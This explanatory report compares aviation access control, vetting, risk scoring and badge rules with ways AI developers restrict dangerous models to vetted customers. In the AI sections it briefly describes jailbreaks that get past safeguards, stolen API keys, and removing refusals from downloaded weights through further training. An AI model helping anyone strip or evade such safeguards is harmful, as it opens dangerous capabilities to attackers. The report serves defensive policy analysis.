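# Access control, vetting and unauthorised activity in aviation, and what carries over to preventing AI misuse

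## What aviation protects against, and what AI misuse means

Aviation security protects airports, aircraft and the people who use them against deliberate harm such as hijacking and sabotage. Much of it is access control, which means deciding which workers may walk up to a parked aircraft, who may learn to fly one, and what to do when a badge goes missing. Governments agreed the first worldwide standards for aviation security in 1974, and auditors have since documented many of its failures. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now face similar decisions. A few of their models are so capable at biology or at finding software flaws that the companies offer the full version only to customers they have vetted.

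### Accidents and deliberate acts

People who work in aviation separate safety from security. Safety deals with accidents, such as an engine failure or a pilot's mistake, while security deals with people who mean to do harm. *Conceptual Boundaries Between Safety and Security in Aviation* (2026), a study of how aviation professionals understand the two words, starts from the same division between unintentional harm and intentional interference.

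The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, defines safety and security separately. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) defines safety as a state in which the risks of flying are reduced to an acceptable level and controlled. Safety is therefore a matter of degree and doesn't require zero accidents. ICAO's *Annex 17 — Aviation Security* (2022) defines security as safeguarding civil aviation against "acts of unlawful interference", the international legal term for deliberate acts, including attempts, that endanger it. ICAO's examples include seizing or destroying an aircraft, taking hostages, forcing a way into an airport facility, bringing in a weapon, and passing on false information that endangers a flight.

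Two further words go with this pair. A *hazard* is a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident, whether or not anyone intends it: a flock of birds, a worn tyre, a gate that does not lock. A *threat*, according to ICAO's *Guide to IRM Appendix A Terminology and Benefits of IRM*, is the capability and intent of a perpetrator to attack civil aviation. It takes both. A man with a grudge and no way into the airport lacks the capability, and a contented mechanic with the keys to the hangar lacks the intent. (Confusingly, ICAO's older safety guidance uses "threat" for the outside difficulties a crew deals with on an ordinary flight.)

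Two ICAO officials argue in Uniting Aviation's *Integrated Risk Management* that intent separates security from safety. This difference leaves anyone trying to score security risks with less data. Equipment failures and human errors leave records that engineers can count, but intent is much harder to measure, and officials often keep what they know about it secret.

Unauthorised activity falls under both headings. A stranger standing on a taxiway is a hazard if he took a wrong door and a threat if he came to plant a bomb, but in either case a pilot has to brake for him, and the same locked door would have kept him out. US law applies the same rule whatever his motive. eCFR's *Part 1540—Civil Aviation Security* (2002), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, prohibits anyone from entering or remaining in a controlled part of an airport without following its access procedures,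 or from using an airport badge in any way other than the one the issuer intended.

Workers inside aviation can also pose a threat through either carelessness or malice. ICAO's *Insider Threat Toolkit* (2022) warns that staff who are lax or unaware of the rules can help an attacker without meaning to. Other workers act on purpose. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020), an audit by the office that examines federal agencies for the US Congress, cites a ground services agent who took a small aircraft in August 2018 and crashed it, and a mechanic whom prosecutors charged in July 2019 with trying to damage an aircraft.

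A measure that helps security can hurt safety. Officials writing in Uniting Aviation give the example of the reinforced cockpit door, which airlines fitted for security and which later became a safety problem. A door strong enough to stop a hijacker will also stop a crew member who urgently needs to get in. Industry representatives told EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, that they wanted safety and security risk management brought closer together. They said one obstacle was that security staff hold classified information and safety staff mostly do not.

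### Who writes the rules

ICAO publishes its standards as annexes to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 17 covers security. Annex 19 covers safety management, and its latest amendment has applied since 26 November 2026. In both, "shall" marks a Standard, which States have to follow, and "should" marks a Recommended Practice. A State that cannot or will not meet a Standard must instead notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO describes the binding force of its Standards as conditional.

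ICAO requires each State to name one authority responsible for aviation security, write a national programme, and make every airport and commercial airline keep a written programme that fits the national one. ICAO does not run airports or issue badges itself. Much of the detailed guidance is in a manual with restricted circulation.

Annex 19 requires States to make airlines, maintenance firms, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services and certified airports run a *safety management system*, an organised routine for finding hazards and dealing with them. The requirement does not cover ground handling firms, which load bags and service parked aircraft, but the new amendment lets each State decide whether to add them. The people who load an aircraft may therefore face strict security checks while their employer has no formal duty to run a safety management system.

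In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is mainly responsible for aviation security. It writes the regulations, issues binding directives when a specific threat appears, and checks compliance at commercial airports, of which there were about 430 in December 2019. According to GAO, airports and airlines do most of the daily work of controlling access, under programmes that TSA approves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for safety and issues certificates to pilots and mechanics. If TSA judges that a certificate holder poses a security threat, it formally notifies the FAA.

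Europe divides the work similarly. The European Union sets common security rules, national authorities apply them, and European Commission inspectors check that they do. For safety, EASA drafts the technical rules, and *The European Aviation Safety Programme* (European Commission, 2022) sets out an EU-level equivalent of the safety programme that ICAO requires of each State. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Transport sets security policy, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates safety and checks that airports and airlines comply with the security rules.

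### One worker's path to the aircraft door

A woman who applies to a contractor at a US airport for a job as a baggage handler will become an *insider* if she gets it. ICAO uses the word for anyone whose role in aviation gives them privileged access or knowledge, expressly including contractors, temporary staff and the self-employed. A later ICAO pamphlet, *Managing Insider Risks* (2022), uses it more loosely for any employee in an airport's operating environment, including taxi drivers. The narrower meaning is more useful for deciding whom to check, because it depends on what the job lets a person do. It still covers many people. In 2019 TSA put the number of workers with unescorted access to the restricted parts of US airports at more than 1.8 million.

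A *restricted area* is a part of an airport that only authorised people may enter. ICAO reserves the term "security restricted area" for the places at highest risk, where other security measures apply on top of access control. The baggage handler's job is in what US rules call the secured area, where airlines board passengers and sort and load their bags. This area falls within a larger category, the Security Identification Display Area (SIDA), and she will have to undergo a background check to work there. Passengers who have cleared the checkpoint are in a separate "sterile area", which they entered chiefly by having themselves and their bags inspected.

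That process is *vetting*: checking a person's identity, history and purpose before granting access, and repeating the check later. *Criminal History Records Checks (CHRC) and Vetting Aviation Workers Guidebook* (Beckman, 2023) describes the steps at US airports, which begin with a badge application. The applicant describes her background and declares that she has no disqualifying convictions. An "authorised signatory", who handles badge applications for the employer, should check the form for gaps. The applicant then shows a trained member of the airport's staff two identity documents, at least one from a government body and at least one with a photograph, and gives her fingerprints.

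The applicant next goes through three checks, which Roth (2016), then inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, listed for Congress. TSA carries out a security threat assessment, which includes checking for links to terrorism. Her fingerprints are checked against criminal records, and she must show that she may legally work in the United States. Under eCFR's *Part 1542—Airport Security* (2002), the airport must also verify her employment history and train her before she starts working alone in the secured area.

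If all goes well she receives *unescorted access*, permission to be in the restricted area without someone watching over her. Until then she may go in only with an escort, who has to accompany her or monitor what she does. The airport also gives her a badge, a *credential* that proves her permission at the point of entry. She may still have the badge after the airport withdraws her permission, and a thief can carry it without ever having had permission. For this reason ICAO advises airports to deactivate the badges of people who leave.

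At the start of a shift she comes to a checkpoint. ICAO requires a person or system to verify her identity and authorisation there, and only people with an operational need or another legitimate reason may pass. Next comes *screening*, the inspection of a person, item or vehicle at the moment of entry. ICAO requires it for workers as well as passengers, although practice varies. In 2018 TSA began its own random screenings of US airport workers. Vetting and screening catch different threats. A handler with a spotless record may be carrying a package for somebody else, and one who intends harm may carry nothing suspicious because everything she needs is already past the checkpoint.

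From the checkpoint she walks out to the aircraft. ICAO requires supervision of people moving to and from it, but she reaches the door with a badge, a uniform and a good reason to be there. Whether she can get to the aircraft depends mostly on decisions that other people made weeks earlier.

### How people reach an AI model

The AI models discussed here consist of a large file of numbers, called *weights*, and software that uses them to produce text, computer code or other output. What a developer can control depends on where the weights are stored and who runs the model.

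Most people reach an AI model through an app or web page, which sends what they type to the developer's computers and returns an answer. Businesses more often use an API (application programming interface), through which their own software sends requests to the model. The credential is then an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. The developer knows whose key it is but not necessarily who is sending each request, since a business may use one key for thousands of customers. Large computing companies also offer models on their cloud platforms alongside other services. They manage the customer accounts, so the developer may know less about who is using the model. The last route is to download the model's weights. Whoever has them can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can neither see what they do with it nor take it back.

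*Safeguards* are measures to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They can also add a *classifier*, a separate program that flags requests or answers likely to be dangerous, and staff can ban accounts that repeatedly trigger it. Users look for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of asking that get past these safeguards. Classifiers and bans work only while the developer or a partner is running the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the classifier and, with some further training, remove the refusals too.

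Safeguards block useful work along with harmful work. A security engineer looks for a flaw in a program to repair it, and an attacker looks for the same flaw to break in. Their requests to a model may be identical, and a classifier cannot reliably infer from the text who is asking or what they will do next. Strengthening a cockpit door creates the same problem, because a door that keeps attackers out also shuts out some of the people it is there to protect.

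One answer is to sell the same model in two forms, as Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas, while vetted organisations can get Claude Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity and life sciences work. Anthropic says the underlying model could serve "both for good and for harm". On a general test of scientific research tasks, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%, so the safeguards made very little difference to performance, at least on that test. A scheme that gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards than the public version is called a *trusted access programme*.

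Aviation's vocabulary fits AI misuse fairly well. A model's skill at finding software flaws is a hazard, whether or not anyone means harm. A person who has access to that skill and wants to break into a hospital's computers is a threat. *Misuse* occurs when someone deliberately uses a model to cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a weapon. It does not include a chatbot that gives bad medical advice by mistake, which is closer to an accident, or a model that does damage nobody asked for.

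Aviation and AI are less alike in who makes the rules. No international body sets access standards for AI as ICAO does for airports, and developers write most of the conditions themselves. Governments sometimes intervene. Anthropic had to withdraw an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved.

### Three groups to control

An AI developer has to control its own staff, approved outside users and the general public, and each group has different access.

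The staff are the insiders, like the baggage handler. Depending on the job, an employee might be able to copy the weights, switch off a classifier or approve an account that should have failed its checks. ICAO's definition of an insider is useful here because it is based on access, not on employer. A contractor's engineer who maintains the machines that hold the weights is therefore an insider too.

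Approved outside users are people or organisations that have asked for a dangerous capability and passed a check. Their counterparts in aviation include flight students and "known consignors", businesses whose security procedures are good enough that their cargo may travel on any aircraft. A check on a student covers one person, but approval of a consignor covers a whole company, including employees the authorities may never have met. Anthropic describes its vetted customers as organisations, so they are closer to consignors, and preventing misuse depends a good deal on how carefully each organisation hands out its logins.

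The general public resembles airline passengers. A developer may know little more about an app user than an email address and a payment card, so it has to rely on screening each request and limiting what the public version will do. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the developer can't screen requests to those copies.

People can also cross from one group to another without permission. Someone who steals an approved user's API key gets that user's version of the model, and the developer's computers will treat the thief as the customer until somebody notices and cancels the key.

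## Listing the hazards and testing the comparison with AI

An airport manager deciding which doors to lock first needs a ranked list of what could go wrong. Aviation safety staff use one method to rank accidents, and security staff use another to rank attacks. The methods differ most in how they treat likelihood. An AI developer deciding whom to vet needs a similar list, mostly of people who would cause harm deliberately, as hijackers do.

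### How safety staff rank hazards

Safety staff begin by looking for hazards. ICAO's *Doc 9859 SMM* (2018), the manual for safety management systems, gives a simple example. A fifteen-knot wind blowing straight down the runway helps an aircraft take off, but the same wind blowing across the runway can push it off the side. Staff therefore have to describe the condition exactly and distinguish it from its possible consequences. Here the crosswind is the hazard, and losing control and leaving the runway are the possible consequences.

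Investigators find some hazards only after something has gone wrong. Staff also look for them earlier by inspecting, auditing, analysing flight data and encouraging employees to report problems. ICAO suggests considering everything from equipment design to recruitment and the pressure to keep flights on time. Hazards can also arise from the way organisations' work interacts. For example, several firms work around a parked aircraft at once, and ICAO advises them to look for hazards together.

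Staff then score each consequence for probability, from 5 (likely to happen many times) to 1 (almost inconceivable), and for severity, from A (an aircraft destroyed and several people dead) to E (hardly any effect). To judge probability, they ask whether anything similar has happened before, how many people follow the procedure and how often the equipment is used. The two scores correspond to a square on a grid called the *risk matrix*. In ICAO's example, an outcome has occurred infrequently (4) and could seriously injure someone (B). Square 4B is intolerable, so the organisation must reduce the risk immediately or stop the activity. A catastrophe that is almost inconceivable (1A) is tolerable, although a manager may have to accept it formally.

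The next step is to choose controls. An organisation can cancel the activity, do it less often, limit the damage, or add backups so that one failure does not spread. Making an accident less likely is usually easier than making it less severe. Before adopting a control, staff should ask whether it works, what it costs, whether the people who must apply it will accept it, whether anyone can enforce it, and whether it creates new hazards, as the reinforced cockpit door did.

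Finally, staff review their work by writing down the assumptions behind each score, auditing the controls and reopening old assessments when a change affects them. The routine relies on past events being a reasonable guide to future ones, as they usually are for bird strikes and worn tyres.

### How security staff score an attack

Security staff start with a potential adversary. In IATA's *Conceptual framework for threat assessment and risk management* (2025), a flow chart from the airlines' trade association, analysts write *threat scenarios* that each name a target, a method of attack and the adversary's role (passenger, non-travelling person or insider). The role matters because it determines which controls the adversary has already passed.

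ICAO restricts its main guide to scoring these scenarios. The public tables in ICAO's *Global Cyber Risk Considerations* (2025) are for cyberattacks, but they take their scale of security consequences from the restricted guide. An analyst gives each scenario three scores:

- *Likelihood* runs from 1 to 5 and reflects what attackers want to do and are able to do. A 5 means that a similar attack has happened in the past few years, or that there is strong evidence of intent and capability. A 1 means that the attack is possible in theory but nobody seems able to carry it out.
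- *Consequence* also runs from 1 to 5, for a reasonable worst case. Tens of deaths score 3, and hundreds of deaths with billions of dollars in losses score 5.
- *Vulnerability* runs from 0.2, where effective measures are in widespread use, to 1, where there are none.

Multiplying the three scores gives the *residual risk*, which can reach 25. The analyst scores likelihood as if current security measures did not exist and counts those measures under vulnerability, so that no measure is counted twice.

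One of ICAO's worked examples shows why a safety control may be useless against an attacker. In the example, someone alters an air traffic controller's text message to a pilot, changing an instruction to climb into an instruction to descend. To detect random errors, the system already attaches a short code to each message, computed from its contents. But an attacker who can rewrite the message can also rewrite the code. The analysts therefore set vulnerability at 0.8, which is multiplied by a likelihood of 2 and a consequence of 3 to give a score of 4.8. They also judge that the attack would be easier for an insider to organise than for an outsider.

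In the same example, cyber specialists propose new protective equipment, but safety specialists reject it because it would add points of failure. The two groups settle on tighter computer privileges, stricter background checks and closer control over who enters the server rooms.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Framework for an Aviation Security Management System (SeMS)* (2025) sets out how organisations should act on these scores. A *security management system* is an organised routine that an airport, airline or cargo supplier uses to find and correct its own security weaknesses. Its ten components include management commitment, incident response and staff education. One senior person, probably at board level, is accountable for security, even after delegating the work. A security manager runs the system independently of other managers and has direct access to that senior person.

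The government tells each organisation about national and international threats. The organisation adds local ones, ideally with help from the police and neighbouring companies, scores them and keeps a register of risks and countermeasures. It reviews the register regularly and whenever the threat changes. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, also benefits. Its *Security Management Systems overview* describes these systems as an essential precursor to a more flexible, risk-based way of overseeing the industry.

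Following the written rules would be easier than assessing risk, but it isn't enough. ICAO's *Global Risk Context Statement* (2012), which nine governments presented to a conference on aviation security, explains that officials draw up international standards in retrospect, so the standards "will always lag behind the threat". The paper also acknowledges that risk assessment is hard to do well. One State had tried the detailed method voluntarily, and its experience suggested that many others would struggle with it.

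### What happens when attackers respond

A hypothetical airport has two threats on its register. Threat A is an intruder who climbs the old perimeter fence and damages a parked aircraft. Threat B is a worker recruited by attackers to put a bomb on a plane. Officials know of no group with anyone inside the airport, so B's likelihood is low, but the airport does not inspect workers when they enter. Vulnerability here runs from 1 to 5, which is ICAO's scale multiplied by five to give whole numbers.

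| | Likelihood | Consequence | Vulnerability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A, old fence | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Threat B, old fence | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Threat A, new fence | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Threat B, after attackers switch | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

The scores are almost level and a fence is cheap, so the airport starts with the fence. Threat A's score drops to 8. The attackers can no longer get over the fence, so they look for a worker to recruit, and B's likelihood rises from 1 to 2. That doubles B's score to 50, which is higher than either threat scored at the start.

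The arithmetic was correct, and the original likelihood for B was a fair estimate of what attackers would do while the fence was weak. An analyst who followed ICAO's definitions would probably not have foreseen the change, because likelihood excludes security measures, so a new fence gives no reason to rescore B. ICAO tells analysts to keep watching for changes in intent and capability, but the attackers may already be recruiting by the time analysts notice a change.

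Counting past attacks would not have helped either. Birds hit aircraft at much the same rate whether or not an airport publishes the figures, but attackers can adapt to what they learn. If nobody has bribed a worker in twenty years, workers may be honest, or attackers may have found it easier to get past the fence. The records are therefore a poor guide to the risk of bribery in the first year with a new fence.

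Critics have made this point about a formula US officials have used to prioritise infrastructure protection, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that methods using it can misdirect defensive spending. ICAO's security tables multiply the same three factors, so much of the criticism applies to them, although they use rough scores instead of probabilities.

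Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail, so he chooses the third. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely now have no chance of happening. A different attacker, unsure of his own judgement, might try whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, and then any ranking would come true.

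A second example from Brown and Cox shows that secrecy doesn't solve the problem. An attacker can strike only one of two ports, East or West. Both sides believe that an attack on East has a 30% chance of succeeding and an attack on West 60%, and that a success at either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. Under conventional analysis, the defender should protect only West. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on West would work. Six times in ten he learns that it would and attacks West, and otherwise he attacks East. Protecting only West then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both ports saves 576,000.

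The three factors can also be correlated. Suppose a guard is away from a gate on half the days and an attacker turns up on half the days. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one-in-four chance that the attacker finds the gate unguarded on a given day. If he watches the gate and comes only when the guard is away, the chance is one in two.

Barry Ezell, a risk analyst whose defence of the formula had prompted the criticism, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples prove little about real assessments. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can mislead, not how often it does so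 in practice.

Brown and Cox also cited forecasting research in which experts' probabilities for political events and conflicts were slightly less useful than random guesses. In another case they cited, researchers building a crisis-warning system found that a simple model could come close to the system's target of 80% accuracy largely by assuming that conflicts would continue as before. Such a model misses every new outbreak, and those are the events defenders most need to foresee.

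The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. In a chapter of Abbas, Tambe and von Winterfeldt's *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, Ezell and his colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits and propose using several approaches together. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) had already partly addressed the problem by estimating likelihood in a way that allows for attackers changing their preferences as defenders spend money. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does least badly across the full range of what an attacker might know.

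Attackers who respond to defences can also give up. In the two-port example, an attacker who can research both ports will find 28% of the time that neither attack would work. Accident prevention has no equivalent to this deterrence, because hazards such as crosswinds don't respond to defences.

Rough scores can rate very different threats the same. On ICAO's tables, an attack that could kill hundreds but nobody seems able to carry out scores 1 × 5, and a common attack with little effect scores 5 × 1. If vulnerability is equal, the two tie, though few managers would treat them alike. Small judgements can also move a threat from one band to another. In the example of the altered message, the analysts round 4.8 up to 5, which moves the risk from low to medium-low.

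Aviation bodies seem aware of some of this. IATA's flow chart includes prompts about whether security measures need randomness, which makes them harder to plan around, and how much confidence the final result deserves. CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, reports in its *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Guide* (2023) that some industries are replacing likelihood with an assessment of the threat itself. For safety work, ICAO now presents the risk matrix alongside other methods, such as the *bowtie*, a diagram of the paths that lead to an unwanted event and the barriers along each one.

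The scores are still useful for roughly ordering a long list. But before buying the fence, the hypothetical airport's managers should have asked where attackers would go next and scored that threat again.

### The same list at an AI company

AI developers face the same displacement. If a developer tightens its checks on applicants for a restricted model, attackers have a reason to steal an approved customer's login instead. The developer's list of hazards therefore has to cover every route to the model, and aviation's main categories are a good start.

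| Aviation | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrupt insider:** a baggage handler takes money to carry a package past the checkpoint | An employee or contractor copies the weights, or approves an account that should have failed its checks | The original weights stay in place, so nothing appears to be missing |
| **Impostor:** an applicant obtains a badge with false papers | A sham laboratory or security firm joins a trusted access programme | The developer may never meet the applicant |
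| **Stolen credential:** a thief uses somebody else's badge | A thief uses a customer's API key | The thief may be abroad, and the customer can go on using the key without noticing |
| **Cleared person who turns:** a mechanic with a clean record damages an aircraft | An approved researcher starts planning an attack | Harmful requests may look like the researcher's usual work |
| **Intruder:** a stranger climbs the fence | A hacker breaks into the developer's network | The hacker can try from anywhere, many times |
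| **Misused equipment:** somebody uses an aircraft as a weapon | Somebody runs a downloaded model without its safeguards | The developer cannot recall or disable the copy |

Jailbreaking doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. A member of the public who uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards has permission to use the model, so they are more like a passenger who gets a weapon through screening than an intruder who climbs the airport fence.

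AI developers tend to start from the hazard, which is what the model can do. The leading ones publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which name the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions each would require. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, it rated Deep Research as medium risk for both. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, recounts these ratings and gives an example of a more specific assessment, in which a developer has to show that its model cannot help a technically skilled user without cybersecurity expertise to find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions.

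The more specific assessment resembles one of IATA's threat scenarios because it describes both a person and a method, but it leaves out the person's role. The same amateur might be a member of the public, an employee of an approved customer or a thief with a stolen key, and a different control would have to stop him in each case. The developer can't find out which of these controls is weakest by testing what the model can do.

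Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, come closer to covering the whole table. They want outside auditors to examine four kinds of risk at AI companies: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, failures of information security such as the theft of a model, and wider social harms such as addiction. Misuse and information security together cover all six rows. They also warn that an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers alter their models and people find new ways to use them. An airport's fence stays where it is between reviews, but a developer has to reopen its register whenever it releases a new model or changes a safeguard, which may be many times a year.

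### Does similar severity justify similar controls?

The table shows that the threats are similar, but not whether the same controls would work. The usual argument for borrowing from aviation is about how many people could die.

Ortega calls a sector "security-critical" if it poses extreme risks to national security, and he includes aviation, nuclear power, research on dangerous pathogens and frontier AI. He argues that the worst case in each could kill at least thousands of people in a short time. He concludes that the way governments handle incidents in the older sectors is a promising template for AI. His proposal is about reporting and responding to incidents, so the argument would have to be extended to cover badges or background checks.

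Aviation meets Ortega's standard of "at least thousands" of deaths only because of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people. His other example, the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 and was an accident that vetting and locked doors would not have prevented. Across the other sectors, the standard groups together dangers of very different sizes. An anthrax leak in the Soviet Union in 1979 killed 68 people, while one estimate for an escaped pandemic pathogen runs to tens of millions.

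Ortega's evidence for AI consists of experts' warnings that it could help someone build a biological weapon or bring down an electricity grid, and OpenAI's rising risk ratings. He did not think the AI systems available to the public in March 2025 posed such threats. Models have become far more capable since then, and companies now withhold some of them from the public. This makes his forecast look more plausible, although a company's caution is weaker evidence than the casualty records he had for aviation.

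Even if the worst cases are alike, that alone is not a reason to use the same controls. A reactor, an airliner and a laboratory might each cause thousands of deaths, but their operators rely on a containment building, a locked cockpit door and filtered air respectively. Consequence is one of three factors in ICAO's risk scoring, and most security measures act on the other two. The possible death toll is a reason to spend a lot on protection, but the choice of protection depends on how an attacker would get in.

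The evidence from other industries supports borrowing at a more general level. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sets of US security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The effective ones had a capable body in charge, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties. They also adjusted their demands to the level of risk and to what each firm could manage. These are features of good enforcement in general, and they provide little evidence about whether a particular lock or background check would work in a new setting. The paper does suggest one direct transfer, which is to give AI developers access to government programmes for vetting personnel. The case for this is strong because officials can examine an AI engineer's identity and history just as they can a baggage handler's.

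*Certified Safe* (2024) takes the comparison with aviation furthest. It proposes requiring developers to get a regulator's approval for their most powerful models, much as the FAA approves each new type of aircraft. Few companies can afford to train such models, and the models go through similar stages of development, so a regulator would have a manageable number of cases. But the regulator would need a list of requirements that make a model safe and experiments to show that the model meets them. The proposal lists both among its main difficulties, and new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow.

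The proposal cites only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010 as evidence of the FAA's success. That figure predates the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people. Even an unbroken record would mainly show that the FAA is good at preventing accidents. Engineers test a wing against gusts, which don't target its weakest point as an attacker might.

Controlling access to an aircraft works partly because of four conditions that don't hold for AI models. Each aircraft is in a single place, a person has to go there to interfere with it, relatively few people have a reason to go there, and everyone finds out if it crashes.

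**Copying.** The worker who took an aircraft in 2018 had only one, and he crashed it, but someone who copies a model's weights can keep them indefinitely and give them to others. A developer can cancel an API key, as an airport can cancel a badge, but it cannot cancel a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. This is a reason to guard weights more strictly than airports guard parked aircraft. Access through an API is much closer to the aviation case, because the model stays on the developer's or its partner's machines.

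**Remote use.** A person with a stolen badge has to turn up at the airport, where a guard can compare his face with the photograph and the police can arrest him. Someone with a stolen API key can use it from a country whose police will not help. But every request passes through computers that the developer or a partner controls, so they can inspect it before the model answers, whereas an airport cannot check each thing a mechanic does to an engine before he does it.

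**Scale.** Vetting 1.8 million US airport workers is already a large undertaking. An AI app may be open to anyone with an email address, and vetting every user as thoroughly would be impractical. A trusted access programme can be small enough for such checks. However, the number of approved organisations will understate the exposure, because each may pass its access on to thousands of employees or to software that sends requests all night. One person can also run many sessions of a model at once, whereas a hijacker can fly only one aircraft.

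**Visibility of harm.** An aircraft crash leaves wreckage, and investigators can usually establish what happened. If an attacker uses a model for one step in breaking into a hospital's network, the hospital sees the damage but not the conversation, and the developer may have a record of the conversation but never hear about the attack. Developers therefore have fewer known incidents to count than airports do, and adversaries make any such count less reliable. ICAO's top score for likelihood requires either a recent attack or strong evidence of intent and capability. A developer that waited for known attacks could leave its scores low for years while people were misusing its model.

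## Setting restricted areas and controlling credentials

Few airport workers need access to the whole site. The operator therefore divides it into zones, decides who may enter each one, and issues badges that machines can check at the door and colleagues can check on the tarmac. *Airport Security* (2002), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the basic US rules, and some of the exact figures are in directives that TSA shares only with people who need them. AI developers have begun to write similar rules for the customers they trust with dangerous models. They also need to restrict access to the computers that hold the model weights.

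### The zones of a US airport

TSA screens workers as well as passengers in the sterile area, which lies beyond the passenger checkpoint. Outside, the *air operations area* includes the ground where aircraft taxi, park and load. Every airport with a full security programme must also have at least one secured area.

SIDA is a status that the operator gives to an area, so it can overlap with other zones. The operator must give it to the whole secured area, any place where workers regularly load cargo onto airliners, and any shed where cargo waits after an airline or freight company has accepted it. The operator may add other places.

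| Zone | Main use | What a worker needs to be there alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sterile area | Screened passengers wait to board | A badge and screening |
| Air operations area | Aircraft taxi, park and load | Permission under the airport's programme, and security information |
| SIDA outside the secured area | Mostly cargo | A criminal record check, training and a visible badge |
| Secured area | Staff load and unload passenger aircraft | Everything a SIDA requires, and a check of employment history |

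Entry controls are also stricter closer to the aircraft. In the air operations area, they need only include "accountability procedures". In the secured area, they must admit only people with permission, shut a person out as soon as the airport withdraws that permission, and distinguish people who may enter the whole area from those who may enter only part of it.

A padlock with a shared key would meet only the simplest of these requirements. When one worker leaves, the airport has to change the padlock and give everybody else a new key. With an electronic reader, the badge office can cancel that worker's number, and the system can let a caterer through one gate but not the next. TSA may approve a different arrangement if it gives the same overall level of security.

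The operator must also detect and respond to anyone who enters without permission. If the layout, staffing or security measures change, it must tell TSA within six hours of discovering the change, or within the time its programme specifies, and explain what it is doing in the meantime.

### What the badge is for

An airport badge shows its holder's face, name, employer and identification number, gives an expiry date, and clearly marks where the holder may go. Workers must wear it above the waist on their outermost clothing. The card reader at the door checks the badge once, and after that only other people can check it. Every worker with unescorted access must therefore *challenge* anyone who isn't displaying a badge, by asking what they are doing there or reporting them.

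A technician who comes for one day to repair a baggage belt needs an escort who has unescorted access and watches him closely enough to notice if he does anything other than the repair. An escort who lets a group of visitors through the door and goes back to his desk has broken the rule, even though the door's records look normal.

Each person may have only one badge at a time, unless he works for more than one company at the airport. To replace a badge, he must declare in writing that the old one is lost, stolen or destroyed. If he has left it at home, the airport can lend him a spare, but it must confirm that he still has permission, limit how long the loan lasts and get the spare back. It must also keep the original switched off until he returns the spare, so that he doesn't have two working badges, one of them out of his sight. The airport must also collect badges from people who leave,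 guard its blank badges and audit the whole system at least once a year.

A TSA directive also requires that workers have access only if they need it. *TSA Could Improve Its Oversight of Airport Controls over Access Media Badges* (2016), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, describes how this works. Each employer's authorised signatory tells the airport which employees have an operational need for a badge, and reports at once when somebody leaves. In its annual audit, the airport confirms that every badge holder is still employed and still needs access. It must renew every badge at least once every two years and immediately deactivate any that go missing. If a baggage handler moves to an office job in the same company, the airport should take her badge back because she no longer needs it.

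### When too many badges go missing

A deactivated badge will not open a door, but it still looks valid. Someone who slips in behind a catering truck can wear one on the tarmac, and staff who glance at the photograph from a few metres away will probably not challenge him. As more of these badges circulate, wearing a badge becomes weaker evidence that the wearer is authorised, and eventually the airport has to issue badges with a new design.

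The usual account of when an airport must reissue all its badges comes from the trade press. AviationPros' *Unaccounted-For Credentials Flying Under the Radar* (2022) says it must do so when more than 5% of its SIDA badges are unaccounted for. The article adds that a 2016 law requires TSA to notify congressional committees when one of the largest airports can't account for 3%. Its writer is the president of RightCrowd, which promotes badge-auditing software, so he has a commercial interest in making the rule sound severe.

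The regulation, section 1542.211, requires an airport to revalidate its badge system or reissue badges if "a portion" of the unexpired ones is missing. It gives no percentage and leaves the details to the airport's own security programme. TSA's directive sets the 5% limit. According to DHS OIG, the limit applies to each non-public area separately, and an airport that exceeds it has to reissue badges only for that area. The 3% figure, as AviationPros describes it, triggers a report to Congress but doesn't require the airport to reissue badges.

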